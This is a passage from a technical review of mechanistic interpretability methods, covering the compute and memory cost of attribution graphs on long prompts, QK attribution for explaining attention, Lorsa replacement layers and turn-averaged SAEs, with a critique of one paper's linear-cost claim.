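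| Prompt length | Feature nodes | Possible edges | Dense matrix, four bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 12,000 | 35 million | 0.55 GB |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 14 billion | 221 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | 140 trillion | 2.2 PB |

A dense matrix reserves space for every pair of nodes, including the three quarters that can't have an edge. Leaving those pairs out could cut the memory to a quarter, but that only makes room for a prompt twice as long.

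Error nodes would add 80 nodes per token in the 80-layer example, increasing the node count by about a third. They take up memory but need no backward passes, because they have no incoming edges.

PLT graphs can be much larger than you would expect from the table. Researchers usually quote a PLT's L0 for a single layer, so the number of nodes per token is that figure times the number of layers. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained PLTs for Gemma 3 4B that keep 48 active features in each of 34 layers, or 1,632 per token. This is seven times as many as in Haiku's CLT. An 80 GB GPU with nothing else in memory could hold the full matrix for about 600 tokens at Haiku's L0, but only about 87 with these PLTs.

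### One backward pass per node

A single backward pass finds all the incoming edges of one target feature:

1. The software runs the model forward on the prompt once and records the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the active features.
2. It places the target's encoder vector at the target's layer and position and runs the model backwards from there. It holds the recorded patterns and denominators constant and blocks gradients at the MLP outputs.
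3. For every earlier layer and position, the pass produces a vector that shows how the target would respond to a small change in the residual stream there.
4. The software takes the dot product of that vector with each source feature's decoder vector and multiplies it by the source's activation. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, so the software adds up the results for every layer the feature writes to before the target.

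Doubling a prompt's length increases the total work of computing its graph at least fourfold, because it doubles the number of passes and at least doubles the work in each pass, which has to cover more positions. Ameisen and colleagues describe the computation as linear in the number of active features, which is true of the number of passes but not of the total work as prompts get longer.

Gradients stop at the MLPs, so a pass only has to go through the attention weights that carry information between positions. In a standard transformer these are two *d* × *d* matrices per layer, so a pass takes about 4 · *L* · *d*² operations per token. As a rough estimate for the 80-layer model, an H100 at 50% of peak speed would take under half a minute to run all the passes for a complete graph at Haiku's L0 with 50 tokens, about 3 hours with 1,000 tokens and 28,000 hours with 100,000 tokens.

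The estimate for 100,000 tokens is too low because it leaves out the work of applying the attention patterns, which connect every position to every earlier one. This work grows with the square of the prompt's length in each pass, and therefore with the cube over the whole graph. At a width of 8,192, it exceeds the rest of the computation beyond about 33,000 tokens. Including it raises the estimate to about 114,000 hours.

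The recorded patterns also take up memory. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern. With 64 heads per layer and two bytes per number, the patterns for 1,000 tokens take up 10 GB. For 100,000 tokens they would take up about 100 TB, so the software would have to recompute them during the passes instead of storing them.

### Ranking nodes without inverting a matrix

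Pruning requires each node's influence on the output, summed over paths of every length. Let *A* be the matrix of rescaled edge weights. Then *A* gives the strength of paths with one edge, *A*² gives the strength of paths with two, and so on. The pruning code that Ameisen and colleagues published finds the total with a matrix inverse, where *I* is the identity matrix:

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

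This works well for short prompts, but the computation needed to invert a dense matrix grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so going from 50 to 1,000 tokens multiplies it by 8,000. The inverse also needs as much memory as the original matrix, which brings the total for 1,000 tokens to 442 GB.

The inverse contains every node's influence on every other node, but pruning requires only each node's influence on the output. The software can find the influence on the output by starting at the logits and passing influence back one edge at a time. In the earlier example of a logit fed by one feature and one error node, the first step back assigns 0.8 to the feature and 0.2 to the error node. The second step splits the feature's 0.8 into 0.4 for a token and 0.4 for another error node, which leaves nothing to pass back.

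This gives the same answer as the inverse. It always finishes because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path in an 80-layer model has more than 81 edges. Each step uses every edge at most once, so the work grows with the square of the number of nodes instead of the cube.

The software still needs the edges, but computing every edge is wasteful because pruning discards nearly all of them. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, though the exact fractions depend on the prompt's length.

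### Exploring the most influential nodes first

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can use an adaptive algorithm that builds the graph backwards from the output:

1. It runs backward passes from the logits to find their incoming edges.
2. It estimates every node's influence from the edges found so far. Features that it hasn't explored have no incoming edges yet, so it treats them as error nodes.
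3. It picks the *k* most influential unexplored features and runs a backward pass from each.
4. It updates the estimates with the new edges and repeats the process until it has explored a set number of nodes.

Suppose a logit gets 50% of its input from feature A, 30% from B and 20% from C. The algorithm explores A first and finds that 80% of A's input comes from an earlier feature, D. D's influence on the logit is at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the algorithm explores D before B, even though D has no direct edge to the logit. If the budget is three features, it then explores B and stops. C remains in the graph as an unexplained 20% of the logit's input.

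With a fixed budget, the number of backward passes no longer depends on the prompt's length. Total compute then grows only as fast as the compute for one pass, which is roughly proportional to length until the attention patterns account for most of it. Memory also grows more slowly, because the software stores only the edges into features it has explored. With a budget of 7,500 features and the L0 from the table, those edges take up about 7 GB instead of 221 GB for 1,000 tokens, and about 700 GB instead of 2.2 PB for 100,000 tokens.

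The saving reduces coverage, especially for longer prompts. A limit of 7,500 features covers 64% of the feature nodes in the 50-token graph, 3% in the 1,000-token graph and 0.03% in the 100,000-token graph. Whether 3% is enough depends on how much of the computation is concentrated in a small share of the features.

Some evidence supports ranking features by influence. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time, a feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output probabilities better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. But that test used influence calculated from existing graphs, while the adaptive algorithm has to rank features before it knows all their edges.

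A larger *k* uses the GPU better by giving it more passes to run at once. But it also updates the ranking less often, so some of those passes may go to features that an updated ranking would have put lower.

### What a limited budget can miss

The algorithm can underestimate a feature's influence but never overestimate it, because it leaves out paths through unexplored nodes. In the example above, suppose B and C both get all their input from another feature, E. E's true influence is 0.50, but the graph shows only 0.30 because the algorithm never explored C.

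The error can be much larger if influence is spread across many weak features. For example, an early feature might supply all the input to 1,000 later features, each responsible for 0.05% of the output. The early feature then has at least 50% of the influence, but the algorithm can only measure this by exploring the 1,000 weak features one by one. If the budget runs out first, the graph may show the early feature as unimportant or leave it out.

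This problem could be common in long prompts. For example, a model that judges the tone of a long letter may combine small contributions from hundreds of words. Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question whether a few token positions dominate graphs over thousands of tokens or whether the computation is spread across many. The adaptive algorithm should work well in the first case and badly in the second.

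A user can detect the problem by checking how much influence ends at unexplored features when the algorithm stops. The software should report this separately from influence that ends at true error nodes. Exploring more features can reduce the unexplored share, but reducing true error requires a better transcoder.

The replacement and completeness scores reflect the problem only if unexplored features are counted as errors. Suppose a node gets 30% of its input from explored features, 10% from error nodes and 60% from unexplored features. Its completeness is 0.30 if the unexplored features count as errors. If the software instead drops them and rescales the rest to sum to one, the completeness comes out as 0.75. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this when scoring pruned graphs by adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position.

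Running the trace again with twice the budget also helps. If new paths appear among the most influential, or the scores rise sharply, the first graph was too small. A stable result is reassuring but doesn't prove that the graph is complete, because thousands of weak features could still be unexplored. Intervening on the original model is another check. If suppressing all the features in the main paths barely changes the output, the graph has probably missed something important.

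### Limiting memory in practice

According to the paper on *circuit-tracer*, the library lets users limit the number of nodes because the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length. This growth slows the trace and can make the matrix prohibitively large. The library offers several ways to limit memory use.

**Capping feature nodes.** Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* explores at most 7,500 features by default. The cap doesn't change with the prompt's length, so graphs for longer prompts will be less complete unless the user raises the cap.

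**Batching.** The library runs 256 backward passes at once by default, so 7,500 features take 30 batches. Larger batches use the GPU better but need more memory, because each pass has its own gradients for every position. For a 1,000-token prompt in the 80-layer example, a batch of 256 needs 4.2 GB for the gradients at one layer. Longer prompts therefore require smaller batches, which lose some of the speedup from batching.

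Offloading decoder weights to disk matters most for CLTs. In the 80-layer example, the decoder vectors of one CLT feature take up about 0.66 MB. The decoders for 235,000 active features would need up to 156 GB, or less if the same features are active on several tokens. Offloading keeps memory use close to that of the original model, but reading from disk takes time.

The choice of output also affects which features fit under the cap. By default, *circuit-tracer* traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. A user can instead trace the difference between two logits, such as those of the right answer and a plausible wrong one. On a long prompt this often makes better use of the cap, because features that support both answers equally cancel out.

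The paper recommends a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. It reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These recommendations are based on model size, so a long prompt may need more memory.

The Gemma 3 PLTs, which cover the largest model in the earlier table, require a different backend (the part of the library that runs the model). The *circuit-tracer* documentation describes this backend as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The 27B model's weights alone take up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, leaving 26 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else.

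### Measured times and prompt lengths

Published traces made with the library use fairly short prompts. Lin reported in August 2025 that Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can run *circuit-tracer* without installing it, limited Qwen3-4B prompts to 64 tokens until its memory use improved. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a model is correct, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, or about 140 tokens at four characters per token.

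| Source | Model | Prompt length | Cap on features | Time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Qwen3-4B | up to 64 tokens | not stated | not stated |
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma 2 2B | up to 550 characters | 8,192 | not stated |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 256 image tokens plus a short text | 7,500 | 20 minutes on one H100 |

The 64-token limit applied to one public service in 2025, so it doesn't show what the library can do on a larger GPU today. The limit in *CodeCircuit* was a choice to avoid long contexts, not a measured point of failure.

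The most informative case is the one Yang and colleagues measured, in which Gemma 3 turns each image into 256 tokens. That works out to about 418,000 active features, so the cap limits the trace to less than 2% of them. If time grows in proportion to the number of features explored, a complete graph would take almost 19 hours.

By the formula for the 80-layer model, an H100 should need only a few seconds for the arithmetic in 7,500 backward passes through Gemma 3 4B, but the trace took 20 minutes. Loading weights, moving data and updating the ranking probably account for much of the difference, though the published time has no breakdown. The estimate of 3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the 80-layer model is therefore far too low for planning. A group can get a better estimate by timing its own software at two or three prompt lengths with the same cap.

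Better software can save some of this time. For *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues rewrote their neuron-tracing code to compute gradients in batches, avoid unnecessary waits between the processor and the GPU, and divide prompts among several GPUs. They say this lets them trace models too large for one GPU. Their benchmark measures time and peak memory on Llama 3.1 8B with short questions about capitals, so it doesn't show how either grows with prompt length.

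On long prompts, neuron tracing has the advantage that it scores all the neurons in one backward pass, whereas the adaptive algorithm has to search backwards from the output. But the scores can be misleading, because a neuron's positive and negative effects along different paths can cancel out.

Finding examples that activate the features in a graph can take longer than computing the graph. After pruning, the graphs that Yang and colleagues made usually had fewer than 2,000 features. Finding the images and text that activated about 1,000 of these features took 20 H100 hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. They saved time by doing this only for features in the graph instead of the whole dictionary. A group that traces many prompts with the same transcoders can store the examples and reuse them.

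They tested their circuits by intervention. In a trace of a picture of Mars, they suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth, and the model's output changed to match. This suggests that a heavily capped graph can still include features that affect the output. However, they ran the interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, so the result is weaker evidence about the original model.

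### A claim of linear cost

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* that the computation needed to build an attribution graph is *O*(*L* · *m* · *s*), where *L* is the number of layers, *m* the dictionary size and *s* the prompt's length. If this were true, doubling the prompt's length would only double the computation. They also report extracting circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

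Most of the computation for a graph goes into its edges, but the formula counts nodes, which are the possible features at every layer and position. If two neighbouring layers have *m* features each, there are up to *m*² pairs to connect, even for a single token. Sparse activations reduce that number, but the formula doesn't include the number of active features or the backward pass for each target.

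In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction*, Uddin and colleagues combine attributions across positions, so each feature has one node in the graph, however many tokens it is active on. This stops the graph from growing with the prompt, but the graph no longer shows which part of a long prompt mattered. The software still has to compute the attributions before combining them.

None of their experiments vary prompt length to test the claim. The algorithmic tasks are short, such as addition with remainders, sorting five integers, and checking whether a string of up to 20 bits has an odd number of ones. The language tasks are standard benchmarks with short passages. A method could handle all of these and still run out of memory on a long document.

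The paper's theorem gives a worst case of *O*(*n*² log *n*) for searching a graph with *n* nodes. If a graph has a node for each active feature at each position, *n* grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so the worst-case time for the search alone grows faster than the square of the length. The paper compares this with *O*(2ⁿ) for trying every possible circuit, but the pruning and adaptive algorithms described above also avoid trying every circuit.

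The reported times are also inconsistent. One table gives 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours) for the 70-billion-parameter model, while another gives 28.4 hours for that size. The two tables agree for the smallest models. A third table lists the running time without the hierarchy as 0.3 times the full method's, although according to the text the hierarchy makes the method faster. That column may show speed instead of time, since removing a validation step, which should save time, raises its value to 1.4.

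These inconsistencies might be simple mistakes, but outsiders can't easily check, because the code is available only on request and the researchers leave confidence intervals across runs to future work. Until someone measures time and memory at several prompt lengths on the same model, a group that wants to trace long prompts should plan for a complete graph to grow at least quadratically with prompt length.

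## Explaining attention in long contexts

Even a complete attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did, because circuit tracing holds attention patterns fixed. In each attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit produces the attention pattern, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what information the head moves between tokens. The graph covers only the OV circuit. Newer work such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has the same gap, since its edges don't count a feature's effect on attention patterns.

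This does little harm when the interesting computation happens in the MLPs, as in the case studies Ameisen and colleagues focused on. But they also found many prompts for which it makes their graphs "essentially useless".

This problem is more likely with long prompts. Suppose a model answers a question about a 50-page contract by copying a date from one clause. The graph would show that the date came from that clause, but it wouldn't explain the hard part, which is how the model used attention to pick that clause out of hundreds of others.

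### Two graphs that skip the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it chose that word over the others.

Induction was already a known mechanism for such completions. An induction head attends to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, here the word after the first "Aunt", and copies it. Earlier methods could find this mechanism in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph might count as a regression.

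The gaps in a graph are harder to fill in from prior knowledge when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. Haiku is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on correct options. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only guess how the features directed attention to B.

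### The attention score as a sum over feature pairs

A head computes a score for each position it could attend to. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Each score depends on the residual stream *x* at the attending position, called the query, and the residual stream *y* at the attended position, called the key:

score = (*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*) / √*d*_head = *x*ᵀ *M* *y*

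*W*_Q and *W*_K are matrices the head learned in training, *d*_head is the dimension of the vectors they produce, and *M* = *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K / √*d*_head. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of *x* and *y* when the other is fixed. So if *x* and *y* are both sums, the score splits into one term for each pairing of a part of *x* with a part of *y*.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to explain attention. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each vector becomes a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. With query features *i* and key features *j*, the score becomes:

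score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢ* · *cⱼ* · *wᵢⱼ* + terms involving a bias or an error

*wᵢⱼ* = *vᵢ*ᵀ *M* *vⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* and *cⱼ* are the features' activations, and *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are their decoder vectors. If a query feature's activation is 2, a key feature's is 3 and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This decomposition is called QK attribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and separates the weights, which come from the model's parameters, from the activations, which depend on the prompt. In the many models that use rotary position embeddings, *M* also changes with the distance between the two positions.

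Some of the bias terms can't affect where the head attends. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and a query feature multiplied by the key-side bias adds the same amount at every key position, leaving aside normalisation and rotary embeddings. A key feature multiplied by the query-side bias, however, can make the head attend more to certain content, whatever the query.

Reconstruction error also affects attention scores more than ordinary edges, because a score is the product of a query and a key, and both contain error. If features account for 80% of a head's input at each position, pairs of features may account for only about 64% of the score.

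### How many pairs there are

Ameisen and colleagues warned in March 2025 that the complexity of this approach grows quadratically. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. A head can attend from each token to itself and every earlier token, so a prompt of *T* tokens has *T*(*T* + 1)/2 pairs of positions. The last column covers all 5,120 heads in the 80-layer example, which has 64 heads per layer.

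| Prompt length | Pairs of positions | Feature pairs, one head | Feature pairs, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1,275 | 13 million | 65 billion |
| 1,000 tokens | 500,500 | 5 billion | 26 trillion |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 260 quadrillion |

Storing every contribution for 1,000 tokens would take about 100 TB at four bytes per contribution, compared with 221 GB for the dense matrix of the attribution graph.

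Kamath and colleagues look up the attributions only for the heads and positions behind an edge they want to explain, so they don't need the full list. A hundred such lookups involve a million feature pairs, however long the prompt is. Each lookup is also fast. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting attention heads that computes the attributions for any query and key in real time.

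A researcher can shorten the list further by adding up all the terms for each feature, which leaves 200 totals instead of 10,000 pairs. But the totals don't show which features interact. For example, when Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. Pairings between these two groups contribute little.

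### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains a head's attention score for a pair of positions, so the researcher first has to know which heads carried the information. A transcoder graph doesn't show this. Its edges can span many layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or skip attention altogether. With 64 heads per layer, that makes 65 options at each layer, or 4,225 routes across two layers and about 10¹⁸ across ten, not counting the different positions a route could pass through. A backward pass can compute the total over all routes, but dividing that total among them is impractical, for CLTs as well as transcoders.

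Kamath and colleagues solve it by placing features between the layers, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this. Two of them, SAEs on attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. So they chose the third, SAEs on the residual stream, with edges between features in adjacent layers.

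Each edge is now the sum of a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads in one layer. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the contribution of head *h*, called its head loading, is:

loading(*h*) = *aₛ* · *aₜ* · (*vₜ*ᵀ *Oₕ* *Vₕ* *vₛ*) · attentionₕ(*s*, *t*)

*Vₕ* and *Oₕ* are the matrices of the head's OV circuit, and the last factor is how much the target's position attends to the source's. The researcher picks the heads with the largest loadings and lists their QK attributions by size.

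The drawback is that the graph no longer has transcoders to make the path through each MLP linear. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that edges through the MLPs may therefore be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt they came from. A group that has only transcoders would also need residual-stream SAEs for every layer.

### What the case studies found

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores came partly from features that matched any name and partly from features that matched the names of aunts and uncles. In an earlier step, other heads copied "Aunt" onto the first "Sally" token, because features for first names interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

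Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The test is precise because it leaves the information that the heads copy unchanged. However, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

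In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also contributed, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts. The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They couldn't fully explain how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens.

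A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow shows most clearly why tracking heads is useful. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both graphs, the features that represent a plausible or a false statement get strong input from fairly similar features on "banana", so explaining the different answers also requires knowing which heads carry the edges. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

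The researchers call these successes first attempts, and they chose the short prompts themselves. The examples show that the method can find mechanisms that ordinary graphs miss, but not how often it does.

A label based on one prompt may also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues examined one of the multiple-choice heads on a broad range of text, and none of the passages that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Another head had three unrelated functions, one of which was linking the two tokens of years such as 1776.

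### Competition between positions

Explaining a key's score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that also depends on the scores of all the other keys. Suppose one key's score is 5 points higher than the rest, which are all equal. Softmax gives it *e*⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each other key. That is 75% of the head's attention in a 50-token prompt but only 0.7% in a 20,000-token prompt, where the key would need a lead of about 11 points to get 75%.

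Explaining how a model retrieves information from a long document requires knowing why thousands of other positions received low attention scores. QK attribution can show this because it includes negative terms and works at every position. But for one head and one query in a 100,000-token prompt, there are a billion feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues look for the important inhibitory effects by hand because they have no automatic way to pick them out.

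The token a head attends to can also be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features to the position of the "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who saw only the attention map would probably have dismissed the link as noise.

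### Replacing the attention layers

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. They first trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer, but gave up after having difficulty training it. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using mixtures of the original heads' patterns. Because these transcoders reuse the original patterns, they can't explain the patterns themselves. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the patterns from matched query and key features. With simple features, they struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 without using too many features at once.

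He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built a working full replacement layer. Their method, Lorsa, replaces each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 heads, each of which writes in a single direction. Only 128 heads are active per token. Groups of 128 heads share query and key weights to reduce the number of parameters, but each layer still has 512 million, compared with 64 million in the original attention layer. The 32 replacement layers have about 16 billion parameters in total, twice as many as the whole original model. The heads have their own QK circuits, so researchers can apply QK attribution to them.

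Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now generate circuit tracing graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder and Lorsa nodes. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

These methods assume that some attention behaviours are spread across several heads. If so, examining one head at a time could mislead. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of their learned heads combined several original ones. But Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that makes sense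 only when several heads are viewed together.

Another option is to change the model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B to use as few attention links as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. The loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, and only 0.44% of the links remained active. Fewer heads then contribute to each edge, which makes it practical to identify them. However, the resulting graphs describe the fine-tuned model, so they are of little use for investigating why an existing model gave a particular answer.

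### The longest contexts tested

All this work used fairly short texts. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, and the sparse version of OLMo-7B was trained on sequences of 512 tokens. Luger and colleagues say that heads that attend over long distances are among the subjects that need more study.

Tests on much longer contexts show only where heads attend. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) divides the text into blocks and searches for those that matter most to each head, without storing complete attention patterns. It then looks for the smallest number of blocks it can keep without changing the model's next two tokens. In a test on Gemma 3 1B with a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of text, the method removed 90–96% of attention links while preserving a visible path from the fact to the output.

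*Stream* claims to scale to 100,000 tokens on consumer GPUs, but its case studies stop at 20,000. Matching two tokens is also a weak test, since the model could diverge on the third. At some pruning levels, the model failed to retrieve facts placed late in texts of more than 8,000 tokens. *Stream* also leaves out the MLPs and doesn't break attention scores down into features.

A group could use *Stream* to find the few links that matter in a long prompt, then apply QK attribution to those links. It would first have to check that its SAEs reconstruct activations well in long prompts, because SAEs trained on short passages may not. If they reconstruct poorly, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) could help, since it offers a way to find query and key features without training a dictionary.

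## Using larger units to keep long graphs readable

The graph for a long prompt can be hard to read even when a group can compute it. In the earlier 1,000-token example, pruning the graph to a tenth of its nodes would still leave about 23,500 features. Researchers have tried to reduce this number by averaging activations over a stretch of text, by treating everything at one token as a single node, and by having software group and label the nodes.

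### Averaging over a conversation turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train SAEs on whole turns of a conversation, where a turn is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn of *n* tokens, with residual stream vectors *x*₁ to *xₙ* at some layer, the SAE learns to reconstruct the mean:

*x̄* = (*x*₁ + … + *xₙ*) / *n*

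loss = ‖*x̄* − SAE(*x̄*)‖²

The mean of several tokens' vectors has as many dimensions as a single token's vector, so existing SAE code works unchanged. Averaging tends to cancel out details that vary from token to token, such as which word comes next, but it preserves topic and tone, which affect many tokens.

The researchers trained an SAE on per-turn averages of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over a large set of real chats, using 32,768 features with about 128 active per turn. One pass over 1.58 million turns took about 1.5 hours on four H100s. An ordinary SAE would have to process 266 million tokens from the same data. The model still has to run on every token to produce the averages, but researchers need to store only one vector per turn.

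This SAE works well on averages and fails completely on single tokens:

| SAE | Normalised error on turn averages | Normalised error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

At any particular token, the turn-averaged SAE is worse than no reconstruction at all.

The nested SAE is an attempt to cover both levels with one dictionary. Der and colleagues divide its features into an inner and an outer half and train with this loss:

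loss = Σₜ ‖*xₜ* − SAE(*xₜ*)‖² + *α* · ‖*x̄* − SAE_inner(*x̄*)‖²

All the features together must reconstruct each token, and the inner half alone must also reconstruct the turn's average. With *α* set to 1, the error on single tokens is 3% higher than the ordinary SAE's, and the error on averages is 20% higher than the turn-averaged SAE's.

They also tried two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's difference from it. This design doesn't work for tracing because changing a turn-level feature shifts every token by the same amount. The differences stay the same, so the graph can't connect the two sets of features.

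### What turn-level features describe

In one test conversation, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The active turn-level features include one for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. The single-token SAE has features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't measure how much the two sets of features differ in general.

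Larger comparisons on 2,000 turns used a language model as the judge. Asked which of two lists of feature descriptions covered a turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged list 87.9% of the time. Asked to match a list to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best single-token list. Turn-level features are therefore better for summarising a message but worse for identifying what is particular to it.

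The judge's preference for turn-averaged lists depends on how the researchers prompt it. When they wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get a fixed format, the preference disappeared, and the judge chose turn-averaged lists 49.1% of the time. A text-similarity measure that uses no judge also ranked turn-averaged features above single-token features, but only by 0.663 to 0.647.

Der and colleagues also applied the method to much longer spans, averaging over two entire documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of a typical training turn. The features still identified topics that the single-token SAE missed, such as macroeconomics in an investment report. This result is encouraging at most, because the two documents came from a pool of around 50. A list of topics for a 30,000-token document also doesn't show where any of them came up.

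### Turn-level attribution graphs

The graphs use SAEs at four layers, with up to 128 features per layer in each turn, so a 14-turn conversation has at most 4 × 128 × 14 = 7,168 feature nodes. Held-out assistant turns average about 168 tokens. If every turn were that long, a graph with separate nodes for each token would have up to 4 × 128 × 14 × 168, or about 1.2 million. The number would be lower if the user's messages were shorter. The size limit of a turn-level graph increases with the number of turns, regardless of their length.

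An edge from feature *A* in one turn to feature *B* in the same turn or a later one is:

edge(*A* → *B*) = (1/*n*_A) · Σₜ *aₜ* · (*v*_A · *gₜ*)

Here *n*_A is the number of tokens in *A*'s turn, *aₜ* is *A*'s activation at token *t*, and *v*_A is *A*'s decoder vector. The gradient *gₜ* measures how much a small change at token *t* would alter *B*'s average input over *B*'s turn. With a turn-averaged SAE, *aₜ* is the same for every token in *A*'s turn.

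Dividing by *n*_A stops long turns from dominating the graph, but it also hides their total influence. If a feature has the same effect per token in a 10-token question and a 1,000-token document, the two edges are equal, although the document's total effect is 100 times larger.

The four layers are also far apart, so an edge from layer 6 to layer 11 combines everything the model does in between, with no transcoders to break that computation into steps.

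The same formula works for single-token and nested features. It adds up each feature's effects over the turn and gives the feature one node, so the researchers could compare all three SAEs on the same kind of graph.

### Testing the turn-level graphs

For one test, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation, with 12 paragraphs. Each paragraph held a different instruction and counted as its own turn. They then asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph, and measured that paragraph's share of the influence coming from the system prompt. For comparison, they measured its share for a neutral request. These are four of the results with the turn-averaged SAE:

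| Question | Instruction it should trigger | Share with neutral request | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your name and who made you? | Name and creator | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| What is 347 times 28? | Show the working in maths | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| Write a sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Which fish live near coral reefs? | Act as a marine biologist | 13.8% | 0.3 |

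The target paragraph's share rose for all eight questions with all three SAEs. That consistency is unlikely to be chance, but the increases are very small. With equal influence, each of the 12 paragraphs would have 8.3%. The maths paragraph reaches only 7.0% even when the question is about maths, so a reader without a neutral request for comparison would probably overlook it. The published results give the increase only for the target paragraph, so another paragraph might have gained more.

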